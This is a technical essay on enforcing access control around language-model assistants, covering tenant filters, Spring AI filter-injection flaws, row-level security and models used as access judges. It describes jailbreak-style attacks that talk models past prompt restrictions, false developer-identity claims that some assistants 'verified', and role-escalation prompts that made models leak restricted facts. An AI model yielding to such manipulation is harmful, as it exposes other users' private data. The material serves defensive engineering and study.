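The easiest way to restrict queries is to state in the prompt that the user belongs to Alder and that every query must be limited to Alder's rows. The model will comply on most ordinary questions. But the restriction then applies only if the model includes it in the query, because nothing else determines the most the user may access.

Park tested prompt instructions meant to restrict database access, using Pandora, an agent built for the test with a sample database of users' own records and restricted ones. The prompts for the classifying step and the SQL step both prohibited access to the restricted tables. A direct request for employee records failed, but a longer message succeeded by repeating false claims about whose data the tables held and adding invented examples of questions and answers. This single demonstration doesn't establish a failure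 rate, but it shows that the prompts don't block access for every input, as access control must.

The model can also leave the condition out by accident. If the bookkeeper asks whether her March invoice is higher than usual, the model may write a nested query, in which the outer query finds Alder's invoice and the inner one computes an average. Each query needs its own tenant condition. If the model adds it only to the outer query, the bookkeeper sees her invoice compared with the average for all the vendor's customers.

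*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorization should be deterministic and stay outside the model, though models can help people draft and review policies.

### Joining the tenant in the application

The host can instead let the model write a filter for month and type, take the tenant from the bookkeeper's session, and join the two conditions with AND. This intersects the access ceiling with whatever the text selects, so the proof that the result stays inside the ceiling applies, provided the database evaluates the AND as the host intended.

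Joining two pieces of text is not enough to guarantee that. Say the bookkeeper asks for "anything from March, or any contract". The model returns "month is March OR type is contract", and the host adds "AND tenant is Alder" at the end. SQL and most filter languages apply AND before OR, so the database reads this as

month is March OR (type is contract AND tenant is Alder).

Suppose 80 of the store's 1,000 documents date from March, 13 of those belong to Alder, and Alder also has four contracts from other months. She should get 17 documents, but she gets 84, including 67 that belong to other tenants. Brackets around the model's conditions would prevent this, as would joining those conditions to the tenant filter as syntax trees instead of text.

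### The Spring AI flaws

Spring AI, a library that connects Java programs to language models and document stores, lets developers build a filter as a tree that keeps the attribute (the key), the comparison and the value in separate fields. A converter then writes the tree as text in the store's query language. In March and April 2026, Spring published two high-severity advisories about converters whose output could differ in meaning from the tree.

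Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (17 March 2026) describes a flaw in how Spring AI built filters in JSONPath, a small language for testing the fields of a stored record. JSONPath uses quotation marks to show where a value begins and ends, so a program must escape any quotation mark inside a value, which means marking it as an ordinary character. Spring AI's converter didn't do this, so a quotation mark in the user's text could end the value early, and the data store would read the rest of the text as part of the filter's logic. A signed-in user could then get past access controls based on metadata and reach other people's documents. The Blackf0g team at the security company SecureLayer7 reported the flaw.

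Let *T* be the condition "tenant is Alder" and *F* the condition from the question. The developer intends *T* ∧ *F*. Text with the right punctuation can change what the store evaluates to

(*T* ∧ *F*′) ∨ *G*,

where ∨ means "or" and the person who supplied the text chose *G*. If *G* is true of every document, so is the whole expression, whatever *T* requires. The tenant condition is still in the query, so a reviewer or a program that merely looks for it would find nothing wrong.

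Six weeks later, on 27 April, Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) reported that several converters still failed to escape keys and values properly, even in the versions released to fix the March flaw. *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026), from Tenable, another security company, gives the details and names the stores for PostgreSQL, Oracle and Couchbase. It does not cite the CVE number, but its publication date and list of fixed versions match Spring's.

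In the PostgreSQL store, the converter places the user's text in a JSONPath expression, and the store's code then places that expression between single quotation marks in an SQL statement. A single quotation mark ends the string in SQL but has no special meaning in JSON, the format the converter uses for values, so correct JSON escaping leaves it unchanged. The converter did not escape keys at all. Tenable reported this two weeks after the March advisory, which suggests that the earlier repair had dealt with JSONPath but not SQL.

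Tenable's test program held five documents from three tenants. An ordinary search for one tenant returned that tenant's two documents, but a search with a crafted key returned all five. The same technique applied to the delete function removed every tenant's documents, because that function selected documents with the same kind of filter.

Tenable's program used only the filter builder and joined no strings itself. The builder could not help because its protection ended with the tree. While the tree exists, nothing inside a value can become an operator. The converter turns the tree into a string, though, and the database parses that string into a new tree. The tenant condition is safe only if, for every tree *t*,

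read(write(*t*)) = *t*,

where "write" is the library's converter and "read" is the database's parser. Spring AI failed this test for trees in which a key or value contained certain characters.

According to Spring, the April flaw affects only applications that pass user-supplied input as a filter expression. Few users type a filter themselves, but in self-querying retrieval the model builds one from the user's question, and a name or phrase copied from that question can become a value in the filter.

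GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springframework.ai/Spring-Ai-Advisors-Vector-Store package* (2026) lists a related flaw in Spring AI's chat memory, which keeps past conversations in a document store and looks them up by conversation identifier. If an application accepted the identifier from the user, an attacker could put filter logic in it and retrieve other users' chat histories, including any passwords or keys in them. A developer might well not treat the identifier as query input, because it looks like a label. If the server generates the identifier instead, the attacker can't choose its contents.

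Spring advised users to upgrade to version 1.0.4 or 1.1.3 for the March flaw and to 1.0.6 or 1.1.5 for the April one. Both advisories attribute the flaws to missing escaping and say that users need to do nothing else, but neither describes the new code. Correct escaping restores the equality above, which also restores the AND that the developer wrote.

Upgrading does not make every application safe. Tenable's test program took the tenant's name from the web request, so even after an upgrade, a user could have asked for another tenant's documents by name, without any injection.

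### Separating identity, values and query

The first step in the fix is therefore for the server to read the tenant from the authenticated session. No field that the user or the model fills in should be able to replace it. The application still has to do this when it uses a managed service. AWS's *ACL-aware retrieval on managed knowledge bases* describes a search that uses access control lists (ACLs) to return only the documents a given user may open. AWS warns that this is filtering and not authorization, because the service does not authenticate anyone and accepts whatever identity the application passes to it. If a model supplies that identity, the service could apply the wrong person's permissions.

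The host also has to run where users cannot alter it. Arceo and Narsing found that a filter in the user's client program blocked every leak in their tests, but a compromised client can skip the filter and call the search directly.

The host should pass values to the database as parameters, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. The database parses the query first and then fills its placeholders with the values. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so the host has to check column names against a fixed list. A parameter also protects only the language it belongs to. If the host builds a JSONPath expression from user text and passes the whole expression as an SQL parameter, the SQL is safe, but the text can still change the JSONPath.

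Finally, the tenant condition should stand outside anything that came from text. For SQL, the host can apply it first, in an inner query:

```
SELECT month, total
FROM (SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE tenant = :tenant) AS own
WHERE (conditions from the question)
```

Here the session supplies the value of ":tenant". An OR in the outer conditions can select only from Alder's invoices, because the inner query has already removed the rest. The host must still build the outer conditions from a parsed tree, because raw text from the model could refer to the full invoices table again. When the model writes the entire query, the database should enforce the restriction, since the host would otherwise have to find and restrict every reference to every table.

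### Letting the database add the tenant

Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong described how a database can enforce access limits by modifying queries in their 1974 paper *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, part of their work on the INGRES database at Berkeley. The system stores a condition for each user and table that describes the rows the user may see. When a query arrives, the system parses it, uses AND to add the stored condition for each table in the query, and runs the modified version. Users can phrase their queries as they like without mentioning their permissions. Because the system adds the condition to the parsed query rather than to its text, it cannot group the conditions incorrectly by misplacing brackets.

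Row-level security is the modern form. The vendor writes a policy for the invoices table requiring each row's tenant to match the current session's tenant, and PostgreSQL applies the policy to every query from the accounts it covers. If a model omits the tenant condition from the inner query that computes an average, PostgreSQL adds it, and the bookkeeper gets the average of Alder's invoices. Row-level security also fails closed, so if a developer enables it for a table without writing a policy, ordinary accounts see no rows.

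The protection depends on which account runs the query and how the database identifies the current tenant. The Supabase demonstration succeeded because the coding assistant connected under a role that bypasses row-level security. In PostgreSQL, the account that owns a table normally bypasses it too. Many applications use one database account for all tenants and write the current tenant into a custom setting at the start of each request. PostgreSQL lets any account change such settings, so a model allowed to write arbitrary SQL can also change the tenant. Untrusted text could then change the trusted state, as it did when the agents that Baig and colleagues tested forged the record of the user's scope. Giving each tenant a separate database account avoids this problem, as long as no account can switch to another.

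| | Model adds the tenant | Application joins it | Database adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tenant | A sentence in the prompt | The session, through the host | The session or the database account |
| What hostile text can do | Persuade the model to drop or change the condition | Change the logic if the host or library joins text carelessly | Nothing, unless it can change the account or the session's tenant |
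| A second mention of the same table | The model must remember the condition again | The host must find it | The database covers it |
| What has to be correct | Every query the model ever writes | Every converter and every path through the code | The policy, the account and the session's tenant |

Even a correct policy does not narrow the engineer's ceiling, which covers both companies.

### Filtering before or after the search

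In a document search, the host can apply the tenant condition before or after the search. When permissions live in a separate service such as OpenFGA, the host can query it for the documents the bookkeeper may open and search only those, or it can search everything and then check each result. Both orders keep forbidden documents out of the answer if the host completes the check before the model reads anything. But filtering afterwards can lose permitted documents, as in the top-three example, and it lets forbidden ones pass through more of the system.

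In Arceo and Narsing's tests, none of 300 probes for another tenant's documents and none of 90 prompt injections returned an unauthorised chunk when their checks were on. With the checks off, between 62 and 80 per cent of the injections returned another tenant's data, a lower share than for plain questions. The search engine returned this data because it was ranking by relevance as usual, not because the injections had manipulated it.

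Arceo and Narsing found that filtering after the search lost nearly all the useful results as the store grew. They measured recall at 5, the share of the correct five results that the user receives. It was 1.000 with 100 chunks in the store, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The search fetched only five times as many chunks as it needed, however large the store was, so in a large store nearly all the fetched chunks belonged to other tenants. Stores that apply the filter during the search avoid this loss, and Arceo and Narsing recommend them for production.

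*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found no such loss in a smaller test. It examines an assistant whose memory holds items from conversations with several people. The system records who may see each item when the item is stored, and ranks only permitted items. Across 10,000 synthetic histories, recall at 5 stayed at 0.974 regardless of how many items about other people competed for a place, while recall for an unrestricted search fell to 0.616. Filtering after the search worked as well as filtering before it, because the search fetched 20 items and at most eight competing items were present.

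The two studies measure exposure at slightly different points. Arceo and Narsing count a leak when the search service returns a forbidden chunk. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* inspects the exact text sent to the model and finds no forbidden items in it.

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Rohith Namboothiri found much worse results for filtering after retrieval. In his *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), which deals with multi-agent systems, this method exposed unauthorised context in 86.1 per cent of base queries. Context is the material that a system gathers for a model, so the figure does not mean that users read forbidden text in 86.1 per cent of answers. It seems to conflict with Arceo and Narsing's zero, but both results can be right if Namboothiri counts a document as exposed once the search has fetched it,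 before the filter removes it. That would be reasonable where one agent searches and another filters, since the searching agent has already handled the document.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, report a much smaller leak. They compared two ways of storing 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. In one, the vectors and metadata were in separate tables and application code merged the results. In the other, a single PostgreSQL query handled both. Over 1,000 simulated queries, the separate arrangement leaked another tenant's documents in two (0.2 per cent), and the single query leaked none. They counted leaks in the search results, with no model involved.

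Neither the 0.2 per cent nor the zero is a rate from real use, because Budigi and Sirigiri simulated faults in the application's filter, and the 0.2 per cent depends on the faults they chose. They attribute the zero to filtering by the database engine and conclude that no application filter can be forgotten. But in the query they print, the application puts the tenant in the WHERE clause, and a developer could forget to include it. Their result supports applying the filter inside the database, but they did not test a row-level security policy that works when the query omits the tenant.

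Their comparison also shows that permissions can go out of date in separate stores. When someone changed a document, the two tables were out of sync for 3.54 milliseconds on average, and Budigi and Sirigiri expect the gap to grow under heavy load. A search in that interval could use the old permissions. A single database can update the document, its vector and its owner in one step. Filtering adds little time. Searches restricted by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds in the single database and 1.77 in the separate tables. Arceo and Narsing's checks added about 19 milliseconds to requests that took several seconds, and most of that time went to confirming the user's identity.

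Whether a filter counts as running before or after the search also depends on the definition used. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) classes PostgreSQL's row-level security as post-filtering, because all tenants share the same index and the database discards hidden rows as it runs the query. Those rows never reach the host, but the time a query takes can still reveal something about them.

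### Missing and wrong labels

All these filters check labels, so they work only if the labels are correct. Microsoft (2026) describes the difficulty of copying documents out of SharePoint, its document-sharing product, where permissions pass down from sites to folders to files. Search indexes and retrieval systems do not interpret those permissions, so an engineering team had to copy them with each document. Microsoft warns against the shortcut of letting the application read every site in the organisation, which recreates the confused deputy problem.

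Liu and colleagues ran four models on a collection of 192 documents and removed the access labels at a rate of 12.5 per cent. When the filter let unlabelled documents through, it admitted 12.5 per cent of the documents it should have refused, and the models copied passages of at least 20 tokens from between 9.4 and 12.5 per cent of them. When the filter failed closed, rejecting unlabelled documents, it admitted none of the documents it should have refused. Failing closed slightly lowered the quality of ordinary answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four models scored from 0.250 to 0.369 with complete labels and from 0.226 to 0.349 with the stricter filter.

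Wrong labels let through 12.5 per cent of the forbidden documents, the same share as missing labels. Failing closed doesn't prevent this, because the documents do have labels. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee explicitly assumes that labels are correct and that nobody changes them after the document enters the store. It also assumes that each sign-in token is linked to the correct tenant and that the store applies the filter it receives. That last assumption doesn't protect against flaws like those in Spring AI, where the stores applied the filters they received, but those filters were no longer the ones the developers had built.

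### A gate with a machine-checked proof

Programmers can make mistakes with escaping, brackets and converters when they write code that reads text. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* removes one class of these mistakes by proving that the code that reads the text is correct. A series of flaws in commercial security gateways prompted the work. In one, an administration page accepted a web request header as proof that the user had signed in, even though anyone could write that header.

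The gate first reduces each web request to a record of exactly 75 bytes. The record contains the session's role, a count of its recent requests, a set of permission bits, eight slots for rules, and numbers for the requested address and method (such as reading or writing). The role and the permission bits come from the sign-in component and never from the request. The gate accepts a request if and only if

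recent requests < limit ∧ (rule 1 matches ∨ rule 2 matches ∨ … ∨ rule 8 matches).

A rule matches a request when their addresses are equal, the rule allows the request's method, the session's role is at least the rule's minimum, and the session holds every permission bit the rule requires. Suppose one rule lets administrators read and change the policy page, and another lets operators read it. An operator's request to change the page matches neither rule, so the system refuses it. Unused rule slots contain a number that no valid request can have, so an empty set of rules refuses every request without a programmer having to write that refusal.

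EverParse, a tool that generates parsers together with proofs about them, produces the program that checks the record. An automated prover then confirms that, for every possible sequence of bytes, the program accepts a record exactly when the record satisfies the stated conditions. It also confirms that the program always finishes and never reads memory outside the record. A short proof on paper connects the stated conditions to the formula above. Since the proof covers all rules that fit the format, an administrator can change the rules without a new proof.

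The format has no wildcards, and the gate compares addresses byte by byte, so it refuses any spelling of an address that the administrator has not listed. When proving a gate in one piece, the prover handled 24 rules but ran out of memory at 32.

The proof depends on several components that it does not cover. The sign-in component has not been proven correct and could assign the wrong role. Neither has the code that copies bytes into the record, but it is short and contains no decisions, so a person can check it by reading. The compiler and the proving tools must also be correct, and another mechanism must force every request through the gate. The demonstration used seL4 for this, an operating system kernel with its own proof, but in a configuration that the proof does not fully cover.

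For the support assistant, the largest omission is the body of the request, which the gate passes to the application unchecked. If the host sends "find invoices for customer 1041" as the body, the gate can establish that the bookkeeper's session may use the invoice search, but it does not check the customer number. A request with Birch's number would pass the same verified check, so the database must still control access to rows. The proof also covers only how the gate itself parses the request, and Li's *ParseGap* (2026) demonstrates that a gate and the program behind it may parse the same command differently.

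## Models that decide who may see what

A gate that compares roles, addresses and tenant numbers cannot apply a rule that depends on the meaning of a text. Suppose Alder's directors let clinic staff see the company's invoices but do not want them to learn about a discount Alder is still negotiating. The discount comes up in contracts, emails and tickets, alongside facts the staff need. Some developers handle such rules by giving a language model the user's role, the rules and the request. The model then returns "permit" or "deny", or removes whatever the user may not see. *LLMAC* (2026) describes one such system, a version of Mistral 7B (a small open model from 2023) fine-tuned to answer each request with a decision and an explanation.

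### Roles from the login system and roles claimed in the prompt

The model can learn the user's role from the login system or from the user. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told each of five assistants that the user was one of its developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. They then asked each assistant to check the claim with questions of its own. Claude declined. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge and not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote technical questions, graded the answers the researchers prepared, and returned "Verified". Llama 3.2 also accepted the user as its developer.

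The user had given no evidence of identity, only answers that anyone could have put together from public material. The false verdicts gave the user no new access in these conversations. Llama 3.2, for example, still refused to reveal server names and keys. But an application that saved "verified developer" as the user's role would give the user that role's permissions by mistake. The study reports no failure rates, so it shows only that such mistakes can happen.

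Taking the role from the login system prevents this, but the host still has to pass the role to the model as text, and the user's message can contradict it. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested models by telling them that the user was an intern and then sending 100 questions with claims such as a recent promotion to executive. Models that had only the disclosure policy in their prompt revealed forbidden facts in up to 73 of the 100 cases. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that the researchers trained to respect roles revealed them in at most eight.

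Srivastav and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate problem, to be handled by defences that run before the model. But better authentication would not have helped, because the system had already supplied the correct role and the models ignored it. A program that looks up the role and compares it with a stored rule can't fail this way, because it doesn't take the user's message as input.

### Checking in one step or two

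*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow database permissions. It used two standard collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles with different access to its tables and columns. A conventional program checked whether the data each role could see was enough to answer each question.

In the one-step design, a single model receives the user's role, the access rules and the question, and either refuses or writes the SQL. In the two-step design, one model writes the SQL without the rules, and another checks the query against them. In one test, a user who could not read the salary column requested average salaries by department. The one-step model wrote the query anyway, while the checker in the two-step design detected the restricted column and refused.

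The researchers scored refusals with F1, which combines precision (how many of the refusals were correct) and recall (how many of the forbidden requests the system refused):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect score is 1. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and these are their scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model writing the SQL | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
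|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version (2025) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The two-step scores are close together partly because GPT-4o-mini appears to have done the checking in every case. When Mistral 7B checked its own queries on Spider, it scored 0.661. The extra step did not always help. With worked examples in the prompt, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on Spider from 0.832 to 0.775.

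Longer policies caused more errors. On BIRD, the two-step score was 0.90 for policies averaging 2,700 characters and 0.69 for those averaging 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that wrongly permitted queries rose from 5.5 to 33.0 per cent, but they give a recall of 0.974 for the long policies. If recall here measures the share of forbidden requests that the system refused, it would imply far fewer wrongly permitted queries. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then continued with the forbidden query, which is dangerous if the host runs any SQL it finds in the output.

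Newer models make far fewer mistakes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that evaluate access policies. Qwen3.5-27B, released in 2026, judged 99.1 per cent correctly. It approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and refused ten of the 767 permitted ones. The wrong approval let a user open a top-level folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 forbidden requests. None of the requests was an attempt to deceive the models, so the results do not show how often an attacker would succeed.

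A low count of forbidden actions can also mislead. In one run on a different set of 160 requests, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to explain its decisions in a fixed structure, and no forbidden action went ahead. But for 58 of the 80 forbidden requests, the host blocked the action only because it could not read the model's output. Only ten of the 80 lawful actions went ahead. When they forced the model to produce valid output, 71 lawful actions went ahead and still no forbidden ones did.

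### ARBITER and the static filter

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago et al., 2025) uses a model to check access before and after a document search. Before the search, the model decides which roles could reasonably ask the user's question and whether the user's role is among them. After the system has written an answer and checked it against the retrieved documents, the model judges whether the user's role may see it. An administrator can change a role by editing its plain-language description.

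The researchers tested it on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each class of character may use only certain spells. They wrote 389 questions, including 261 that the system should block and 128 that it should answer. They compared it with a static filter that admits a document only if the user's class appears in the document's tags.

| Model (release year) | ARBITER accuracy | ARBITER F1 | Static filter accuracy | Static filter F1 |
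|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 14B (2024) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The two systems differ more in security than their scores of 0.89 and 0.93 suggest. With Qwen2.5-14B, ARBITER had a recall of 0.91, so it failed to block about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions. The static filter had a recall of 0.98 and failed to block about five. Both wrongly refused roughly a quarter of the permitted questions, so ARBITER let more forbidden questions through without giving noticeably more useful answers.

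The static filter's mistakes came from the search, which missed relevant documents, and from the answering model, which had learned the game's rules in training and answered without a document. None came from comparing roles with tags. The second kind of mistake should be rarer in the support assistant, because a model is much less likely to have learned Birch's contracts in training. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that their system's shortfall could be unacceptable where access control must be absolute.

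### Writing out the authorization before the answer

Klisura and colleagues found that models made better access decisions when they reasoned in writing first. Without this step, GPT-4o-mini's best one-step score on Spider fell from 0.832 to 0.743. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write out such reasoning every time. The host puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt and attaches labels to documents and tools. Before answering, the model writes a trace stating which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match.

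The training examples cover users with the right permissions, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none. If *X* is everything in the prompt, *T* the trace and *Y* the answer, the model produces both with probability

π(*Y*, *T* | *X*) = π(*T* | *X*) · π(*Y* | *X*, *T*).

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B (2025), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) on five datasets covering knowledge from training, supplied documents and tool calls. The trained models rejected nearly all unauthorised requests. For authorised users, they were usually almost as accurate as models given ordinary fine-tuning, but on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Mistral's score fell from 67.3 to 57.0 per cent.

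On questions about hazardous knowledge, attacks by users with the wrong permission succeeded at most 0.27 per cent of the time, even when another model wrote persuasive prompts or refined them automatically. Qwen3-1.7B was weaker against users with no permissions, who got forbidden answers 6.5 per cent of the time without any attack and 9.1 per cent with an attack that imposed an unusual writing style.

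These are good results, but they do not establish the restrict-only property. *X* includes the user's question as well as her permission labels, and both factors in the equation depend on *X*, so a question can influence the trace and the answer. In one experiment, the researchers inserted false statements into the traces of authorised users, and the refusal rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. This suggests that the trace controls the answer, so an attacker who could make the model write a false "match" would probably get the data.

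Fine-tuned models may also do worse on unfamiliar policies. When Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Spider's permissions without such a trace, it scored an F1 of 0.933 on Spider but only 0.663 on BIRD.

Chain-of-Authorization is useful when a model has learned a restricted fact in training, because the host can't withhold that fact by filtering documents out of the prompt. The alternatives are to train separate models for different groups of users or to keep restricted data out of training.

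### Redacting the documents or adjusting the answer

Users are often allowed to see only part of a document, so refusing the whole request withholds too much. Selective disclosure aims to give them the permitted part. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) does this by editing retrieved documents before they reach the answering model. An administrator writes constraints in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of patients", and the host attaches each constraint to the chunks most similar to it. When a question arrives, the host retrieves the relevant chunks, ranks their constraints, and passes the chunks and the highest-ranked constraints to a redacting model. The redacting model's prompt omits the question, so an instruction in the question cannot make the model leave the names in.

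The redacting model can either rephrase the text or list the sensitive passages for a program to replace with placeholders. A test on 20 synthetic articles compared both methods against a single prompt that contained the unredacted documents, the constraints and the question. The models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, both from 2024. The privacy score is the share of relevant constraints that an answer satisfies, and the completeness score measures how much of the permitted information it includes.

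| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, prompt injection | Completeness, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rephrase first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replace passages first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Redacting first helped most under attack, because the answering model could reveal only what the redacting model had missed. But the redacting model still missed a lot, and even for ordinary questions, the better method broke 17 per cent of the relevant constraints.

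Srivastav and colleagues give the answering model access to all the information and train it to adjust the detail of its answers to the user's role. When an intern asks about next year's hiring plan, the model answers that the personnel team is working on it. A department manager learns that the company plans 30 new hires and 15 replacements, and an executive also gets the budget of $2.3 million. During training, the model writes several answers to each question. A second model scores their detail and penalises forbidden facts, including paraphrased or rounded ones. Training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

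The tests covered synthetic company records with four roles and adapted clinical notes with three. The table gives the percentage of answers that disclosed at least one forbidden fact.

| Model and method | Company records | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (2024), policy in the prompt | 46.5 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025), policy in the prompt | 17.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 6.3 | 9.7 |
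| Llama 3.1 8B (2024), trained | 14.8 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025), trained | 16.6 | 27.2 |

GPT-4.1-Nano judged whether each answer leaked. In a small check, it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 29 of 30 answers.

Only the redact-first approach can satisfy the restrict-only property. Suppose the host prepares a redacted copy of each document for each role, using only the document, the role and the rules. Those copies form an access ceiling. If the answering model receives nothing else from the store, no question can make it reveal a redacted passage. If the redacting model misses a passage, the ceiling contains a mistake, as it would if a contract were filed under the wrong tenant, but the user's wording did not cause it.

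SD-RAG as built falls short of this in two ways. The host applies only the highest-ranked constraints, and the ranking method that performed best uses each chunk's similarity to the user's question, so the wording of a question can affect which constraints the host applies. Al Masoud and colleagues also assume that nobody has planted instructions in the documents, because such instructions could disable the redaction. That assumption isn't safe for the support assistant, since customers write the tickets.

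Redacting each document in advance under every constraint would solve the ranking problem. The researchers redacted at question time because redaction is expensive, policies change, and some constraints apply only when several chunks appear together. Redacting in advance would not protect against planted instructions, so a person would have to check the redacted copies of any document that outsiders can edit.

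Contextual Candour sets no hard limit on which documents in the prompt the model can disclose. Whether the intern sees a forbidden fact depends on what the model writes, which depends on her question. The restrict-only property holds only if she is entitled to see everything in the prompt, in which case the training just adjusts how much detail she gets.

### Whether a model has to judge

Srivastav and colleagues argue that organisations cannot express rules about meaning as document permissions. If a paragraph contains both a public growth figure and a confidential acquisition, the system must either withhold the growth figure or reveal the acquisition. They consider it impractical to split and label millions of documents finely enough to avoid this. They also argue that the model sometimes needs the restricted fact to write a permitted answer. For example, to tell an intern that the company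 was "profitable", it may need the revenue figure of $42.5 million, which the intern is not allowed to see.

Phil Windley takes the opposite view in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (December 2025). He argues that authorization is about authority, not language, so a deterministic system has to decide it before the host builds the prompt. One component evaluates the policy, and another limits the data to what the policy allows. The host then writes the prompt from the user's request and the permitted data. "If your access control lives in a prompt, it isn't access control," he writes, because a prompt can instruct a model but cannot limit what it is able to do.

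Klisura and colleagues offer efficiency as another reason to tell the model about permissions. In their simulation of 2,000 database requests, an agent that could retry failed queries made 5,168 model calls when it ignored permissions and 2,734 when it checked them first. Checking first also cut the average response time from 4.4 to 0.5 seconds. This is compatible with Windley's position as long as the database still enforces the rules, because the model's check then saves time without deciding access.

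The experiments support Windley when a rule concerns stored facts. Klisura and colleagues, Lorenzo and colleagues, and Jing and colleagues (in their OpenFGA and Cedar test) all compared models' decisions with answers from permissions, tags or policy engines, so a program could have made those decisions without a model. For instance, PostgreSQL can enforce the same table and column permissions that Klisura and colleagues put in their prompts.

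For rules about meaning, no such program exists, and models have been much less reliable. The trained models in Contextual Candour leaked in 6 to 38 per cent of answers. As Srivastav and colleagues point out, document permissions alone cannot separate a growth figure from an acquisition in the same paragraph. In their profitability example, however, the answering model does not need to see the revenue, because somebody could write "the company was profitable" in advance and label it as suitable for interns. This works for predictable questions but becomes impractical when users can ask anything, which is where the case for a model's judgment is strongest.

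### A model that can only veto

A compromise is to have fixed rules set the maximum access and let the model only refuse, so that even a model with poor judgment cannot allow anything the rules forbid. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, builds this into the format of the model's output, which has no field for a general "allow" or "deny". The model can report a concern that stops an automatic grant or sends it to a person, but it cannot raise the limit or supply a missing permission.

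Jing and colleagues tested the drawbacks of adding vetoes by combining three models so that a request went ahead only if every model approved it. Safeguard is an OpenAI model from 2025 that judges requests against a written policy.

| Models that must approve | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
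| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Giving a second judge a veto is worthwhile when the first judge is weak and the second is accurate. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 wrong approvals and only eight lawful ones. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval and 171 lawful ones.

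The policy engines that supplied the correct answers would have admitted all 767 lawful requests and no forbidden ones. If an engine made the decision and Qwen3.5-27B could veto it, security would not improve and ten lawful requests would fail. With Safeguard, 179 would fail. When a program can compute exactly what the rules allow, a model's veto based on the same rules can only make the system less useful. A model can still help by checking something else, such as whether a permitted action fits the user's task.

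The compromise is most attractive when no program can compute the exact ceiling, but it guarantees much less in that case. Suppose six of Alder's 40 documents mention the discount under negotiation. The host can set the ceiling at the other 34, which is safe but withholds the invoices and contract terms in those six. Or it can set the ceiling at all 40 and ask a model to block answers that reveal the discount. The model's mistakes still cannot expose Birch's data, which is outside the ceiling, but the discount is disclosed whenever the model fails to block an answer that reveals it.

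Srivastav and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a second model edited answers under the same disclosure policy. Qwen2.5-14B leaked information in 46.5 per cent of its answers about the company records when it worked alone, 33.8 per cent when it also edited its answers, and 10.4 per cent when GPT-5.1 edited them. An editor that rewrites text can add to it, so it has more power than a veto, unlike a program that only deletes the passages a model points out.

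For some rules, no amount of engineering can remove these mistakes. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Let *B* be the set of forbidden outputs, and assume that the model can produce any finite text. They prove that

an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable,

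where "decidable" means that some program can always determine whether a given text belongs to *B*. If such a program exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. A program can search through prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, and then see whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text, so *B* is decidable.

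If *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and obtain an exact guard, which cannot exist. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

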